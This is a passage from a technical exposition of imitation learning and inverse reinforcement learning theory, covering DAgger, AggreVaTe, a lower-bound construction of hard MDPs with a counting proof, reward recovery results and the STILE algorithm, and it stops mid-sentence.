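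These figures cover only queries, not computing time, and updating 2^50 weights in every round would be impractical. Ross and Bagnell suggest instead fitting a regression to predict the expert's values, then choosing the action with the best predicted value. Their guarantee for this version improves more slowly as data grows, because the gap to the expert depends on the square root of the regression error.

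### DAgger

If the learner has to estimate each value by letting the expert finish an episode, it gets one number per episode. An expert who names actions can label every state, giving 51 labels in a 51-step episode. Ross and Bagnell therefore thought action labels would be more practical in many settings.

DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation") is the older algorithm that uses such labels, and AggreVaTe extends it. The learner first trains a policy on demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks for the expert's action in every state it visits, adds these state-action pairs to the data and trains again on everything. After several rounds, it keeps the policy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, since a poor first policy may mostly visit states that a better one would never reach.

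The performance difference lemma gives a guarantee for DAgger too. Let u be the most that a single departure from the expert's action can lower the expected total reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states it visits itself, each term in the lemma is at most u times the chance of disagreement at that step, so the total gap is at most uHe.

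How useful this is depends on u. On a 100-step path where the robot can climb straight back after a slip, u is 0.01, and a policy that disagrees once in a thousand steps loses at most 0.001. If the ditch is inescapable, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1, about twice the 0.049 that such a policy loses. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a small u "recoverability", and list recoverability and an expert that can be queried as the conditions DAgger needs.

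If Π contains the expert and the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner needs very few action queries. It keeps a list of the policies that agree with all the answers so far. In each round, it draws a policy from the list at random before every action, stops at a random step, asks for the expert's action and removes the policies that would have acted differently. If this removes a fraction p of the list, p was also the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert in that state. So if the learner disagrees often, the list shrinks quickly. Since the expert policy always stays on the list, the values of p over all rounds add up to at most log|Π|.

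After T rounds, the expected gap to the expert, averaged over the rounds, is therefore at most uH log|Π|/T. With the numbers above and u = 1, about 7,100 episodes with one query each are enough to bring this bound down to 1/4. Six million is therefore far more than a deterministic expert requires, although AggreVaTe's bound also covers experts who randomize their actions.

A small u reduces the number of queries further. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) also counts the states that the expert labels, rather than whole episodes, and proves that action queries can require fewer labelled states than behavioural cloning.

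### When no policy can follow the expert

If the expert is not in Π, the list of policies can become empty, and DAgger can select the wrong policy. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that only counts disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

The same can happen to the robot. Suppose one policy in Π steps *out* into the ditch and then plays *straight*, while the inside policy steps *in* and then plays *straight*. Each disagrees with the expert once in three steps, so DAgger does not favor either, although the first has value 0 and the second has value 1. AggreVaTe distinguishes them at the first step, where the expert's Q-value is 0 for *out* and 1 for *in*.

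But the expert's values can also mislead, because they are calculated as if the expert will be driving from then on. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The expert takes the short road. Every policy in Π would fall off it, but some could drive the long one.

Suppose the short road has value 1 for the expert and the long road has value 0.8 for every policy. Π contains two policies that differ only at the junction, and both make the same fatal mistake on the short road. At the junction, the expert's Q-value is 1 for the short road and 0.8 for the long one, so AggreVaTe shifts its weights towards the policy that takes the short road. On the short road, both policies get the same low score, so the weights do not shift back. The learner ends up with a value close to 0 although Π contains a policy with value 0.8,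 and more queries make the weights worse. A learner that also used its own rewards could detect that it kept falling and try the long road, so AggreVaTe fails on this example but not every algorithm does.

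## The hard family of MDPs and the counting proof

In the example of the two roads, a learner that also used its own rewards could avoid AggreVaTe's mistake. Jia and colleagues constructed a set of MDPs, the hard family, in which the safe road is one of exponentially many, and neither the expert's values nor the learner's own rewards show which one it is. Their theorem is as follows.

For every horizon H and every C up to 2^H, there is a class Π of C policies and a family of MDPs, each with two actions, on the order of 2^H states, and an expert outside Π. To come within 1/4 of the expert's value on every MDP in the family, a learner must make on the order of C calls to a generative model or C queries to the expert value oracle.

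The theorem, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues applied to IRL, holds even though the learner may use both sources in any order, query any state, and return any policy, including one outside Π. The oracle's answers are exact and the expert is optimal. The spanning capacity of Π is also C, so at this accuracy a learner with only a simulator would need a number of calls of the same order. In the worst case, then, the expert reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor, but if the expert is in Π, a multiple of log C queries is enough.

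### Building the family

Each MDP in the family has a secret string b of H − 1 bits and a secret label, 0 or 1, for each of 2^H states in the last layer. The function f* gives these labels. An episode has three parts.

- **Steps 1 to H − 2.** The learner walks down a binary tree, with action 0 leading to the left and action 1 to the right. There are no rewards. This part is the same in every MDP, and the learner may know it in advance.
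- **Step H − 1.** The learner is at one of 2^(H−2) leaves. One of them, s_b, is special. It is the leaf reached by playing the first H − 2 bits of b. At s_b, the action that matches the last bit of b earns a reward of 1 and the other action earns 0, and both lead to a dead end. At every other leaf, both actions earn 0 and lead to one of the 2^H labelled states, chosen uniformly at random.
- **Step H.** In a labelled state, the action that matches the label earns 1 and the other earns 0. In the dead end, both actions earn 0.

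No episode can earn more than 1 in total. (The original definition also includes a second copy of the tree, which no policy can reach from the starting state.)

Π contains one policy for each string of H − 1 bits. The policy π_b plays the first bit of b at step 1, the second bit at step 2 and so on, whatever state it is in, and plays 0 at step H. These are the open-loop policies from the earlier tree example, except that they have no choice at the last step. Each one takes a different combination of leaf and action at step H − 1, so the spanning capacity equals the number of policies. For a smaller C, Π contains the policies for only C of the strings, and b is one of those strings. The construction therefore covers classes of up to 2^(H−1) policies rather than 2^H, but a factor of two does not change the order of the bound.

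The expert knows b and all the labels. It plays the rewarded action at s_b and the correct label in every labelled state. Further up the tree it can take either action, because it will earn 1 from any leaf. All optimal policies have the same Q-values, so how the expert breaks these ties does not affect a learner that sees only values. The expert is outside Π because it plays 1 in some labelled states and 0 in others, while every policy in Π plays 0 in all of them. The exceptions are MDPs in which every label is 0, and these can be removed from the family.

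### Four steps in full

Let H = 4 and b = 101. The first two actions choose one of four leaves, which we name 00, 01, 10 and 11 after those actions. The special leaf is 10, and the rewarded action there is 1. There are 16 labelled states, and we suppose eight of them have label 0. Π contains eight policies.

| Policy | Leaf at step 3 | Action at step 3 | Reward at step 3 | State at step 4 | Value |
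|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 0 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |
| 001 | 00 | 1 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |
| 010 | 01 | 0 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |
| 011 | 01 | 1 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |
| 100 | 10 (special) | 0 | 0 | Dead end | 0 |
| 101 | 10 (special) | 1 | 1 | Dead end | 1 |
| 110 | 11 | 0 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |
| 111 | 11 | 1 | 0 | Random labelled state | 1/2 |

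Six of the policies miss the special leaf and earn a reward whenever they land on a state with the label 0, so the value of each is exactly the share of labels that are 0. If a coin toss decides each label, this share typically differs from 1/2 by at most about 1/8 with 16 states, and by at most about 10^−8 with H = 51.

A learner can't use the values to work toward the right policy bit by bit, because getting more bits right doesn't reliably raise a policy's value. Policies 001 and 111 each have two of the three bits right but do no better than 010, which has none right. Policy 100 also has two bits right, and it does worst of all.

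Even at this size the family is large. There are eight possible strings and 2^16 possible labellings, which makes 524,288 MDPs.

### What the expert's values reveal

The expert's Q-values, for every state-action pair that a policy can reach, are as follows.

| State and action | Number of pairs, H = 4 | Number of pairs, any H | Q-value | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, steps 1 to H − 2 | 6 | 2^(H−1) − 2 | 1 | Nothing |
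| Ordinary leaf | 6 | 2^(H−1) − 2 | 1 | One string is not b |
| Special leaf, rewarded action | 1 | 1 | 1 | One string is not b |
| Special leaf, other action | 1 | 1 | 0 | The whole of b |
| Labelled state, matching action | 16 | 2^H | 1 | One label |
| Labelled state, other action | 16 | 2^H | 0 | One label |
| Dead end | 2 | 2 | 0 | Nothing |

Before the last step, all but one of the Q-values equal 1. With H = 4, 13 of the 14 values are 1. With H = 51, there are about 2.25 × 10^15 state-action pairs, and only one has value 0. The learner can query the special leaf without recognizing it, because the expert's value for the rewarded action there is 1, the same as elsewhere. A simulator call is slightly more informative, because either action at s_b leads to the dead end and so reveals the leaf.

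The labelled states hide the path. If the ordinary leaves led to the dead end instead, the expert's Q-value would be 1 for each action on the way to s_b and 0 for each action that leaves the path. A learner could then find b with one value query per step, or 50 queries with H = 51. The labelled states replace those zeros with ones, because an expert who knows the labels can still earn 1 after leaving the path. A learner who does not know them can expect only 1/2. The expert's values therefore do not help the learner find the path, whereas in Ross and Bagnell's example of the two roads they are misleading.

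The random jump to a labelled state is also essential. If each leaf led to one fixed labelled state, the learner could pick any ordinary leaf, ask for the label of the state behind it, and return a policy with value 1. More generally, if transitions are deterministic and the start is fixed, a learner that may return any policy can follow an optimal expert along a single path and memorise the expert's actions. With the random jump, the learner cannot choose which label it will face, so it has to know a large share of them. There must therefore be exponentially many labelled states, since the learner could ask for every label if there were only a thousand.

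The single 0 at the special leaf is not needed for the hardness. We could change the MDP so that the unrewarded action at s_b leads to a random labelled state, like the actions at the other leaves. The expert's Q-values before the last step would then all be 1, and the oracle would give no information about b.

### Why a policy in Π can match the expert

With H = 4, policy 101 disagrees with the expert in eight of the 16 labelled states, but it never visits any of them. It goes to the special leaf, collects the reward of 1 and ends the episode in the dead end. Its value is therefore 1, the same as the expert's. For every H, π_b also matches the expert's value, so Π contains a policy as good as the expert even though it does not contain the expert itself.

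This makes the theorem stronger than it may first appear. When a class lacks the expert, we might expect the learner to fall short simply because no policy available to it is good enough. We could then ask for less, namely a policy nearly as good as the best one in Π. Li writes this weaker guarantee as

J(π_E) − J(learner) ≤ min over π in Π of [J(π_E) − J(π)] + ε.

In the hard family, the minimum on the right is 0 because π_b matches the expert. The weaker guarantee is then the same as the original one, and the theorem rules out both for any learner that makes only polynomially many queries. The only difficulty is finding π_b. The theorem does not rule out guarantees that measure misspecification in another way, such as by the distance between a policy's distribution of episodes and the expert's.

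### The proof

Jia and colleagues sketch the argument. The learner can get a good policy either by finding b and returning π_b or by learning enough labels to do well from an ordinary leaf. Both take exponentially many queries when C is of order 2^H. Li suggests that a formal proof can follow the one for a related theorem, which bounds how well any learner can tell two groups of MDPs apart. A simpler comparison gives the order of the bound and also covers learners that combine the two approaches.

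Suppose b is drawn uniformly at random from the C strings in Π and each label is set by a fair coin toss. A learner that succeeds in every MDP of the family must succeed on average over these random choices. Let q be the total number of simulator calls and value queries the learner makes. Assume C is even, so that there are C/2 leaves where s_b might be.

The proof compares the real MDP with a decoy in which every leaf is ordinary. Until the learner queries the special leaf s_b, it gets the same answers in both. In the decoy, its queries cannot depend on b and cover at most q of the C/2 leaves, so the probability that they include s_b is at most 2q/C.

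If the learner never queries s_b, it returns the same policy as it would in the decoy. That policy may still reach s_b by chance. But its probabilities of reaching the different leaves add up to at most 1, so its probability of reaching s_b, averaged over the C/2 possible positions of s_b, is at most 2/C.

**Learning labels.** Otherwise the episode ends in a random labelled state. If the learner knows n of the 2^H labels, it plays correctly in those n states and can only guess in the others. Its expected reward is

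n/2^H + ½ · (1 − n/2^H) = 1/2 + n/2^(H+1).

To raise this to 3/4, the learner must know n = 2^(H−1) labels, or half of them all.

Since n is at most q, adding the three contributions gives

expected value ≤ 1/2 + 2q/C + 2/C + q/2^(H+1).

C is at most 2^(H−1), so the last term is at most q/(4C), and the expected value is at most 1/2 + (2.25q + 2)/C.

Suppose the learner comes within 1/4 of the expert with probability 0.9. Its value is then at least 3/4 with that probability, so its expected value is at least 0.675. This requires 2.25q + 2 to be at least 0.175C, so q must be at least about C/13 when C is large. At least half of these queries go to one of the two sources, so the learner makes at least about C/26 simulator calls or at least about C/26 value queries. This proves the theorem for classes of up to 2^(H−1) policies.

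The constant could be improved but not the order, because a learner with a simulator can try one action at each candidate leaf until it reaches the dead end, which takes at most C/2 calls, and then find the last bit with at most one more. With value queries alone, it may have to check both actions at each leaf, which takes up to C queries.

The argument also applies to a learner that can only run episodes from the start, because each episode passes through one leaf and at most one labelled state. The accuracy of 1/4 can also be replaced by other constants. A policy that guesses in the last layer has a value of about 1/2, and any fixed target above that, such as 0.6, leads to a bound of the same order.

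With H = 51, there are 2^49, or about 5.6 × 10^14, leaves to search. By the proof, the learner needs at least 8.7 × 10^13 queries, which would take about 2,800 years at a thousand per second. With an expert inside a class of the same size, the bound for AggreVaTe was about six million. Learning labels is no quicker, since a million of them raise the learner's expected reward by only about 2 × 10^−10. After ten million episodes, the learner has about a one in 56 million chance of having found the special leaf and only about a 2% chance of having seen any labelled state twice.

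### AggreVaTe on the hard family

AggreVaTe does worse than this bound requires, because on the full class of 2^(H−1) policies it never finds b, however many queries it makes.

At steps 1 to H − 2, both actions have the value 1, so every policy's weight grows by the same factor and the relative weights don't change. The same happens at an ordinary leaf. At a labelled state, every policy in Π plays 0, so they all get the same score.

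The policies' scores differ only at s_b, where those whose last bit matches that of b score 1 and the others score 0. Half of all policies have the right last bit, and together they lead to every leaf equally often, so AggreVaTe learns the last bit of b but nothing about the path. A person who saw the 0 would know that this was the special leaf and return to it. AggreVaTe doesn't use this information because it scores a policy on what it would do in the current state, not on whether it would get there.

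With H = 4, the learner's first two actions remain random, and it reaches leaf 10 in a quarter of its episodes. After enough rounds, it nearly always plays the rewarded action there. In the other three quarters, it lands on a labelled state and earns 1/2 on average. Its value tends to

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625,

which is below the target of 0.75. With H = 51, it reaches the special leaf about once in 5.6 × 10^14 episodes, so its value stays at about 1/2.

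The proof of AggreVaTe's guarantee breaks at the line that uses realizability, which requires some policy in Π to score at least as well as the expert on the states the learner visits. When H is large, the learner almost never visits s_b. The expert then scores 1 at every step. Every policy in Π scores 1 at the first H − 1 steps and about 1/2 at the last, so its average score is about 1 − 1/(2H). With H = 51, the shortfall is less than 0.01, which looks harmless. But the performance difference lemma multiplies the average by H, and the shortfall becomes

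H × 1/(2H) = 1/2.

The bound therefore guarantees a value of only about 1/2, which is what the algorithm gets. With H = 4, the same calculation gives a loss of 3/8, because the learner reaches a labelled state three times in four and loses 1/2 each time. This again agrees with the value of 0.625.

This loss is the extra term in Ross and Bagnell's theorem that more data cannot remove. π_b does no worse than the expert on the states π_b visits, but on the states the learner visits during training, it looks no better than any other policy with the same last bit. The algorithm could discover π_b's advantage only by visiting s_b repeatedly, and its scores do not guide it there.

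### Adding the expert to Π

To make the realizable guarantee apply, the learner could enlarge Π to include the expert. Since it does not know which MDP it is in, it would have to add an expert for every possible labelling. There are 2^(2^H) labellings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 2^H.

With H = 4, this means at least 65,536 policies instead of eight, which is still manageable. With H = 51, specifying a single policy takes 2^51 bits, or about 281 terabytes. AggreVaTe's bound grows only with log|Π|, but here log|Π| is exponential in H. With the constant set to one, as before, the bound rises to 2.6 × 10^20 queries, so searching all the leaves would be quicker.

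A better algorithm could not make the larger class useful, because the counting proof allows the learner to return any policy. The learner fails because the labels have no pattern, so knowing some of them does not help predict the rest. If the learner knew that f* was one of a million rules, any two of which disagreed on about half the states, then 30 or 40 labels from randomly chosen states would usually be enough to identify it. The learner could then play correctly in every labelled state and earn 1 from any ordinary leaf, without finding b.

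Structure of this kind can help even when Π does not contain the expert. Viano and colleagues developed an algorithm, OVI, that starts from a class of candidate value functions and queries the expert's actions in states the learner visits. It requires one of the candidates to be the expert's Q-function, but does not require a policy class that contains the expert. When the total reward is at most 1, OVI uses at most order H⁵ log(A) log|Q|/ε⁴ expert queries, up to logarithmic factors, where |Q| is the number of candidates. This is consistent with the lower bound, because every labelling in the hard family gives the expert a different Q-function. A class containing them all would have at least 2^(2^H) members, so log|Q| would also be exponential in H.

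## From expert queries to demonstrations and unknown rewards

The learner in the lower bound sees the rewards and can ask the expert about any state. An IRL learner has only demonstrations, access to the environment and a class R of candidate rewards. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues apply the bound to IRL, arguing that a learner with less help cannot do better. This argument is mostly right, but whether it holds depends on how the expert chooses between equally good actions.

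### Running an IRL algorithm with a simulator and an oracle

Suppose an IRL algorithm succeeds on every MDP in the hard family with N demonstrations and m steps in the environment. A learner with a simulator and an expert value oracle could run this algorithm and supply everything it asks for:

- **Candidate rewards.** The learner hands over the reward functions of all the MDPs in the family, which it knows in advance.
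- **Environment steps.** It makes one simulator call for each step and withholds the reward.
- **Demonstrations.** It simulates each one with value queries, taking the better action at each step.

This uses NH + m simulator calls and 2NH value queries. By the theorem, at least one of these numbers must be of order C, where C is the number of policies in Π. In either case, NH + m must be of order C or more.

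The counting proof also gives a constant. The learner needs at least about C/13 queries in total, so 3NH + m must be at least about C/13. With H = 51 and C = 2^50, a million demonstrations make 3NH only about 1.5 × 10^8, so the algorithm would still need about 8.7 × 10^13 environment steps.

### How the expert breaks ties

The instruction to take the better action is the weak point, because the two actions are tied in the tree and at the ordinary leaves. Jia and colleagues say that their bound extends to an expert who names actions, but they do not say which action the expert names in a tie. Li adds only that the optimal policy is not unique. The rest of this discussion of ties is derived from the construction, not from a published theorem.

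The direct expert and the leftward expert are both optimal. The direct expert walks to the special leaf s_b and takes the rewarded action there. The leftward expert plays 0 whenever two actions are tied, so it walks to the leftmost leaf, lands in a random labelled state and plays the correct label. Both earn 1 and have identical Q-values.

Their demonstrations are very different. With H = 4 and b = 101, the direct expert plays 1, 0, 1 and ends in the dead end. A learner learns b from this one demonstration, returns the policy π_b and earns 1. It uses one demonstration and no environment steps, so NH + m is only H, and the claimed bound is false for this expert. The simulation fails because the learner would have to break ties between actions as the direct expert does, which requires already knowing b.

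The leftward expert plays 0, 0, 0 and then reveals the label of one random state. (This assumes that s_b is not the leftmost leaf, which rules out only two of the possible strings.) The learner can imitate the rule "play 0 when tied" without knowing b, so the simulation works and the bound holds. A worst-case result needs only one bad expert, so the conclusion of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stands, though it does not apply to every optimal expert in the family.

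The same test applies to other experts. If the expert tosses a fair coin at each tie, the learner can toss coins too, and the bound holds. With H = 51, a million demonstrations from this expert have about a two in a billion chance of including a visit to s_b. If the expert instead plays the bit of b for that step with probability 0.9 at every tie, the learner can take a majority vote at each step, and 11 demonstrations are enough to recover all 50 bits with probability above 98%.

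A real expert might not be indifferent, because the special leaf gives its reward one step earlier than the labelled states. An expert with even a slight preference for early rewards would go there. This is easy to fix by having the rewarded action at s_b lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at the last step. All rewards would then arrive at the same time, and the expert would be indifferent again.

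### What hiding the rewards adds

For the leftward expert, the reduction actually understates the difficulty, because it gives the stronger learner rewards that the IRL learner never sees.

A learner that cannot see rewards could try every leaf and recognise s_b by the dead end, but it still would not know the last bit of b, which determines the right action there. The leftward expert never visits s_b, so its demonstrations do not reveal that bit either. If a fair coin sets the last bit, the learner's expected reward from going to s_b is only 1/2.

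It can do better only by learning labels, and it learns at most one from each demonstration. Its expected value is therefore at most

1/2 + N/2^(H+1),

however many environment steps it takes. As in the counting proof, it needs an expected value of at least 0.675, so N must be at least 0.35 × 2^H. With H = 51, that is about 7.9 × 10^14 demonstrations. The reduction allowed the learner to replace demonstrations with exploration, but here exploration is no substitute.

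This holds even when Π is small. Let H = 4 again, and suppose Π contains only the policies 100 and 101, one with value 1 and the other with value 0. Both pass through the same states. A learner that saw rewards could identify the better policy after one episode, but the IRL learner has no evidence about which is better.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows why with a one-step example. An expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, which she values at 1, 0.99 and −1 respectively. She always eats the muffin, so her demonstrations do not show that she likes cake and hates soup. A learner that can also choose the muffin does not need to know this. But if we restrict Π to cake and soup, the learner has to guess, and more demonstrations do not help.

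So when R is unrestricted, misspecified IRL can fail even if the horizon is short and the search is easy. Jia and colleagues' theorem is interesting because it holds even when the learner can see rewards and query the expert, which would immediately solve the muffin problem.

### Three possible goals

Whether IRL is "impossible" here also depends on what we ask of the learner. Write r* for the true reward and π̂ for the policy the learner returns. There are at least three reasonable goals:

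- **The expert's value:** J(π̂, r*) ≥ J(π_E, r*) − ε.
- **The best value in Π:** J(π̂, r*) ≥ max over π in Π of J(π, r*) − ε.
- **The smallest worst-case gap:** the largest value of J(π_E, r) − J(π̂, r) over r in R is within ε of the smallest that any policy in Π can achieve.

The first two goals coincide in the hard family because π_b matches the expert, and the theorem rules out efficient learning for both. The worst-case gap differs because it also counts rewards in R other than the true one. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this gap to define the goal of IRL, although the theorem they cite concerns value under the true reward.

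For example, suppose R contains every non-negative reward function whose total over an episode is at most 1, and the expert is the leftward one, with H = 4, b = 101 and eight of the 16 labels equal to 0.

Policy 101 is perfect under the true reward, but R also contains a reward that gives 1 for a correct label and 0 at s_b. Under this reward, the expert gets 1 and policy 101 gets 0, so the policy's worst-case gap is 1. The same thing happened to the robot's inside policy when we added a reward for staying on the edge of the path.

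Policy 000 does better, with a gap of at most 1/2 under every reward in R. It takes the same path as the expert and plays a different action only when it lands on a state with label 1, which happens half the time. No policy in Π has a smaller worst-case gap, because they all play 0 in every labelled state and so earn at most 1/2 under the reward for correct labels.

The learner can find policy 000 by copying the expert's first three actions from a single demonstration. This achieves the learner's goal without exploration, but the policy's value under the true reward is only 1/2.

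| | Direct expert | Leftward expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a demonstration, b = 101 | 1, 0, 1, then any action in the dead end | 0, 0, 0, then the label of a random state |
| What N demonstrations reveal | All of b | At most N labels |
| Policy in Π with the smallest worst-case gap | 101 | 000 |
| Its worst-case gap | 0 | 1/2 |
| Its value under the true reward | 1 | 1/2 |

(The gap of 0 assumes that the direct expert plays 0 in the dead end, as policy 101 does.)

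The theorem therefore does not rule out efficient learning for the worst-case gap. With the leftward expert, the goal is easy to meet because it requires so little. Guarantees that compare a policy's distribution of episodes with the expert's are similar.

We could make the goal more ambitious by shrinking R. If R contained only the true reward, the worst-case gap would be the true gap. But a learner that received this R would also receive b, because the reward function specifies which action is rewarded at s_b. We therefore cannot use the hard family to show that the problem is hard when R is that small.

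The worst-case gap can still be hard to minimise in other problems. Suppose the expert can jump straight to a goal state but the learner cannot. The learner has to go through a binary tree in which only one of 2^(H−1) action sequences leads to the goal. Let R contain only rewards for the final state. The policy that follows the right sequence has a worst-case gap of 0, and every other open-loop policy has a gap of 1. The demonstrations show where the goal is but not how the learner can reach it, so the learner has to try sequences until one works.

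If the expert walks to the goal when it starts inside the tree, a value oracle would make this problem easy, because the expert's Q-values would show the right path. The difficulty here comes from having only demonstrations, whereas the hard family remains difficult even with the oracle.

### Recovering rewards with polynomially many samples

IRL looks tractable in another body of theory, which studies how to recover the reward rather than how to find a good policy in a restricted class. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so much of this work tries to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal.

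Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a generative model and let it ask for the expert's action in any state. Their algorithm samples all states and actions equally often, estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, and returns the feasible set for the estimated problem. They measure accuracy by requiring every reward in the true set to be within ε of some reward in the estimated set at every state, action and step, and vice versa. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is of order

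H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S),

and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

This formula is polynomial in the number of states S, but the hard family has about 2^H states. With H = 51, the learner can reach about 3.4 × 10^15 of them. If we set the constant to one and ε to 1/4, the formula gives about 5 × 10^37 samples, far more than searching every leaf would take.

There is also no conflict when S and A are small, because the spanning capacity is at most SA, so the lower bound is small too. In any case, the algorithm of Metelli and colleagues does not use a restricted policy class.

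Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain polynomial bounds without a simulator. One of their algorithms uses a fixed set of recorded data, and another explores the environment and queries the expert as it goes. They conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. But their bounds are also for tabular MDPs and grow with the number of states.

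They also restate a classical result of Ng and Russell (2000) that shows what the learner can recover. Every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − average of V(next state) − penalty(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state and the step, as long as it is 0 after the last step. The penalty is 0 for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for other actions. If we add up the rewards over an episode, all the V terms cancel except V(start), so a policy's value is V(start) minus its expected total penalty.

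The expert's behaviour thus determines which actions can carry a penalty, but not how large the penalty is. Under the true reward in the hard family, the penalty for going right in the tree is 0, because the actions are tied. The leftward expert's behaviour is equally consistent with a penalty of 1, and a learner that assumes this larger penalty will avoid the path to s_b. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a reward of zero everywhere is feasible for any expert, and it gives the learner no reason to prefer one policy to another.

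### Linear structure

For problems with too many states to count, Lazzati and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. They prove that recovering the feasible set can still require on the order of S samples of the expert's behaviour, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it in any state.

They therefore replaced the feasible set with a graded measure. The incompatibility of a reward r is how far the expert's value under r falls below the best possible value under r. In the muffin example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup is not feasible, but it is nearly right, with an incompatibility of only 0.01.

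The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the best possible value from the exploration data and the expert's value from the demonstrations. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. In a linear MDP, it needs on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, up to logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states S.

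This does not help in the hard family, because the features must be fixed before the learner knows which MDP it is in, and expressing every possible labelling takes more than 2^H features.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to suboptimal experts at the same rates, and to tabular problems where the learner has only recorded data. In the second case, the bound also grows with 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the recorded policy visits a state-action pair. The leftward expert reaches each labelled state with probability 2^−H, so data recorded from it would make this factor 2^H.

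Even with a perfect estimate of compatibility, a misspecified learner would not know which policy to choose. In the example where Π contains only 100 and 101, one candidate reward function rewards action 0 at s_b and another rewards action 1, with the same labels in the last layer. The leftward expert earns 1 under both, the maximum possible, so both have an incompatibility of 0. CATY-IRL would be correct to accept both, but the learner still could not tell which of its two policies has value 1 and which has value 0.

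## Imitation that needs few demonstrations

On the hard family, a learner that cannot see rewards may need exponentially many demonstrations, but other results need far fewer. If a class of 2^50 policies contains the expert, a bound by Foster and colleagues shows that behavioural cloning comes within 1/4 of the expert's value with 90% probability after about 1,200 demonstrations, without access to the environment. Even when the class lacks the expert, some algorithms need a number of demonstrations that grows only with log|Π|.

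These results are consistent with the lower bound, which concerns how much reward the learner earns. The algorithms search for the policy in Π that behaves most like the expert, which is a different goal.

### Hidden rewards and total variation distance

Suppose all the learner knows about the reward is that its total for each episode lies between 0 and 1. To be safe, the learner needs a policy with a small worst-case gap over all such rewards. This gap is closely related to a distance between probability distributions.

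The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. We can measure the distance between a policy and the expert this way, using their distributions over whole episodes. The policy's expected total reward cannot fall short of the expert's by more than this distance, because the total reward is between 0 and 1 and depends only on what happens in the episode. An adversary can make the shortfall equal to the distance by finding the event for which the expert's probability exceeds the policy's by the most, then giving a reward of 1 at the end of every episode in that event and 0 in all other episodes.

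The adversary can do this only if the last state shows what happened earlier. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore state the result for accretive MDPs, in which each state records everything that came before it. Text generation is an example, since the state is the text so far. In any accretive MDP,

largest J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) over all such r = total variation distance between π and π_E.

In other MDPs, the total variation distance can greatly overstate the imitator's loss. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps and stumbles at each one with probability 0.001, but always stays on the path, while the expert never stumbles. About 9.5% of the robot's episodes contain a stumble, so the distance is 0.095. If the state recorded past stumbles, the reward could be 1 for a walk with no stumbles and 0 otherwise, and the robot would lose 0.095. If the state shows only the robot's position, the reward at each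 step can't depend on earlier stumbles. The robot then loses at most 0.001, because the rewards it could lose by stumbling add up to at most 1 over the whole walk.

Much of the theory uses the Hellinger distance instead. Its square is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all episodes, where p and q are an episode's probabilities under the two policies, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The total variation distance lies between half the squared Hellinger distance and the Hellinger distance itself, so if either distance is close to zero, the other is too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) concludes that, in a worst-case sense, imitation is essentially the same problem as learning the expert's distribution of episodes in Hellinger distance.

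That conclusion depends on how little the learner knows about the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* studies learning to answer questions from examples of good answers. Its goal is based only on reward, so the learner has to be right nearly as often as the demonstrator but need not match the demonstrator's distribution of answers. For example, if the demonstrator gives each of two correct answers half the time and the learner always gives the first, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1/2, but the learner loses no reward. Matching the distribution is the natural target only when the learner cannot rule out a reward that favours the second answer.

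### STILE

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues introduced the algorithm STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning) for policy classes that don't contain the expert's policy. A Scheffé tournament chooses among candidate distributions by comparing them in pairs.

STILE compares occupancy measures, averaged over the steps of an episode so that the frequencies add up to 1. We write d^π for the averaged occupancy measure of policy π and d^E for the expert's. The learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate d^π for every policy in Π. It does not know d^E, but it has N state-action pairs from demonstrations. STILE measures closeness by the L1 distance, ‖d^π − d^E‖, the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. This is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

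The obvious approach would be to estimate each policy's distance from the expert and take the smallest. But as Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, point out, the number of samples needed to estimate such a distance grows with the number of possible outcomes. In a large state space, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations. STILE avoids this problem by using the demonstrations only to check differences between policies in Π:

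1. For every ordered pair of policies π and π′, the learner builds a witness function f. It is +1 on the state-action pairs that π visits more often, −1 on those that π′ visits more often, and 0 where they are equal. The average of f under π minus its average under π′ is exactly the L1 distance between the two policies. No other function with values between −1 and 1 separates them by more.
2. The learner collects all these functions in a set F, which has at most |Π|² members.
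3. For every policy in Π and every f in F, it subtracts the average of f over the demonstrations from the average of f under the policy. The policy's score is the largest of these differences.
4. It returns the policy with the lowest score.

In one line, the learner returns the policy that achieves

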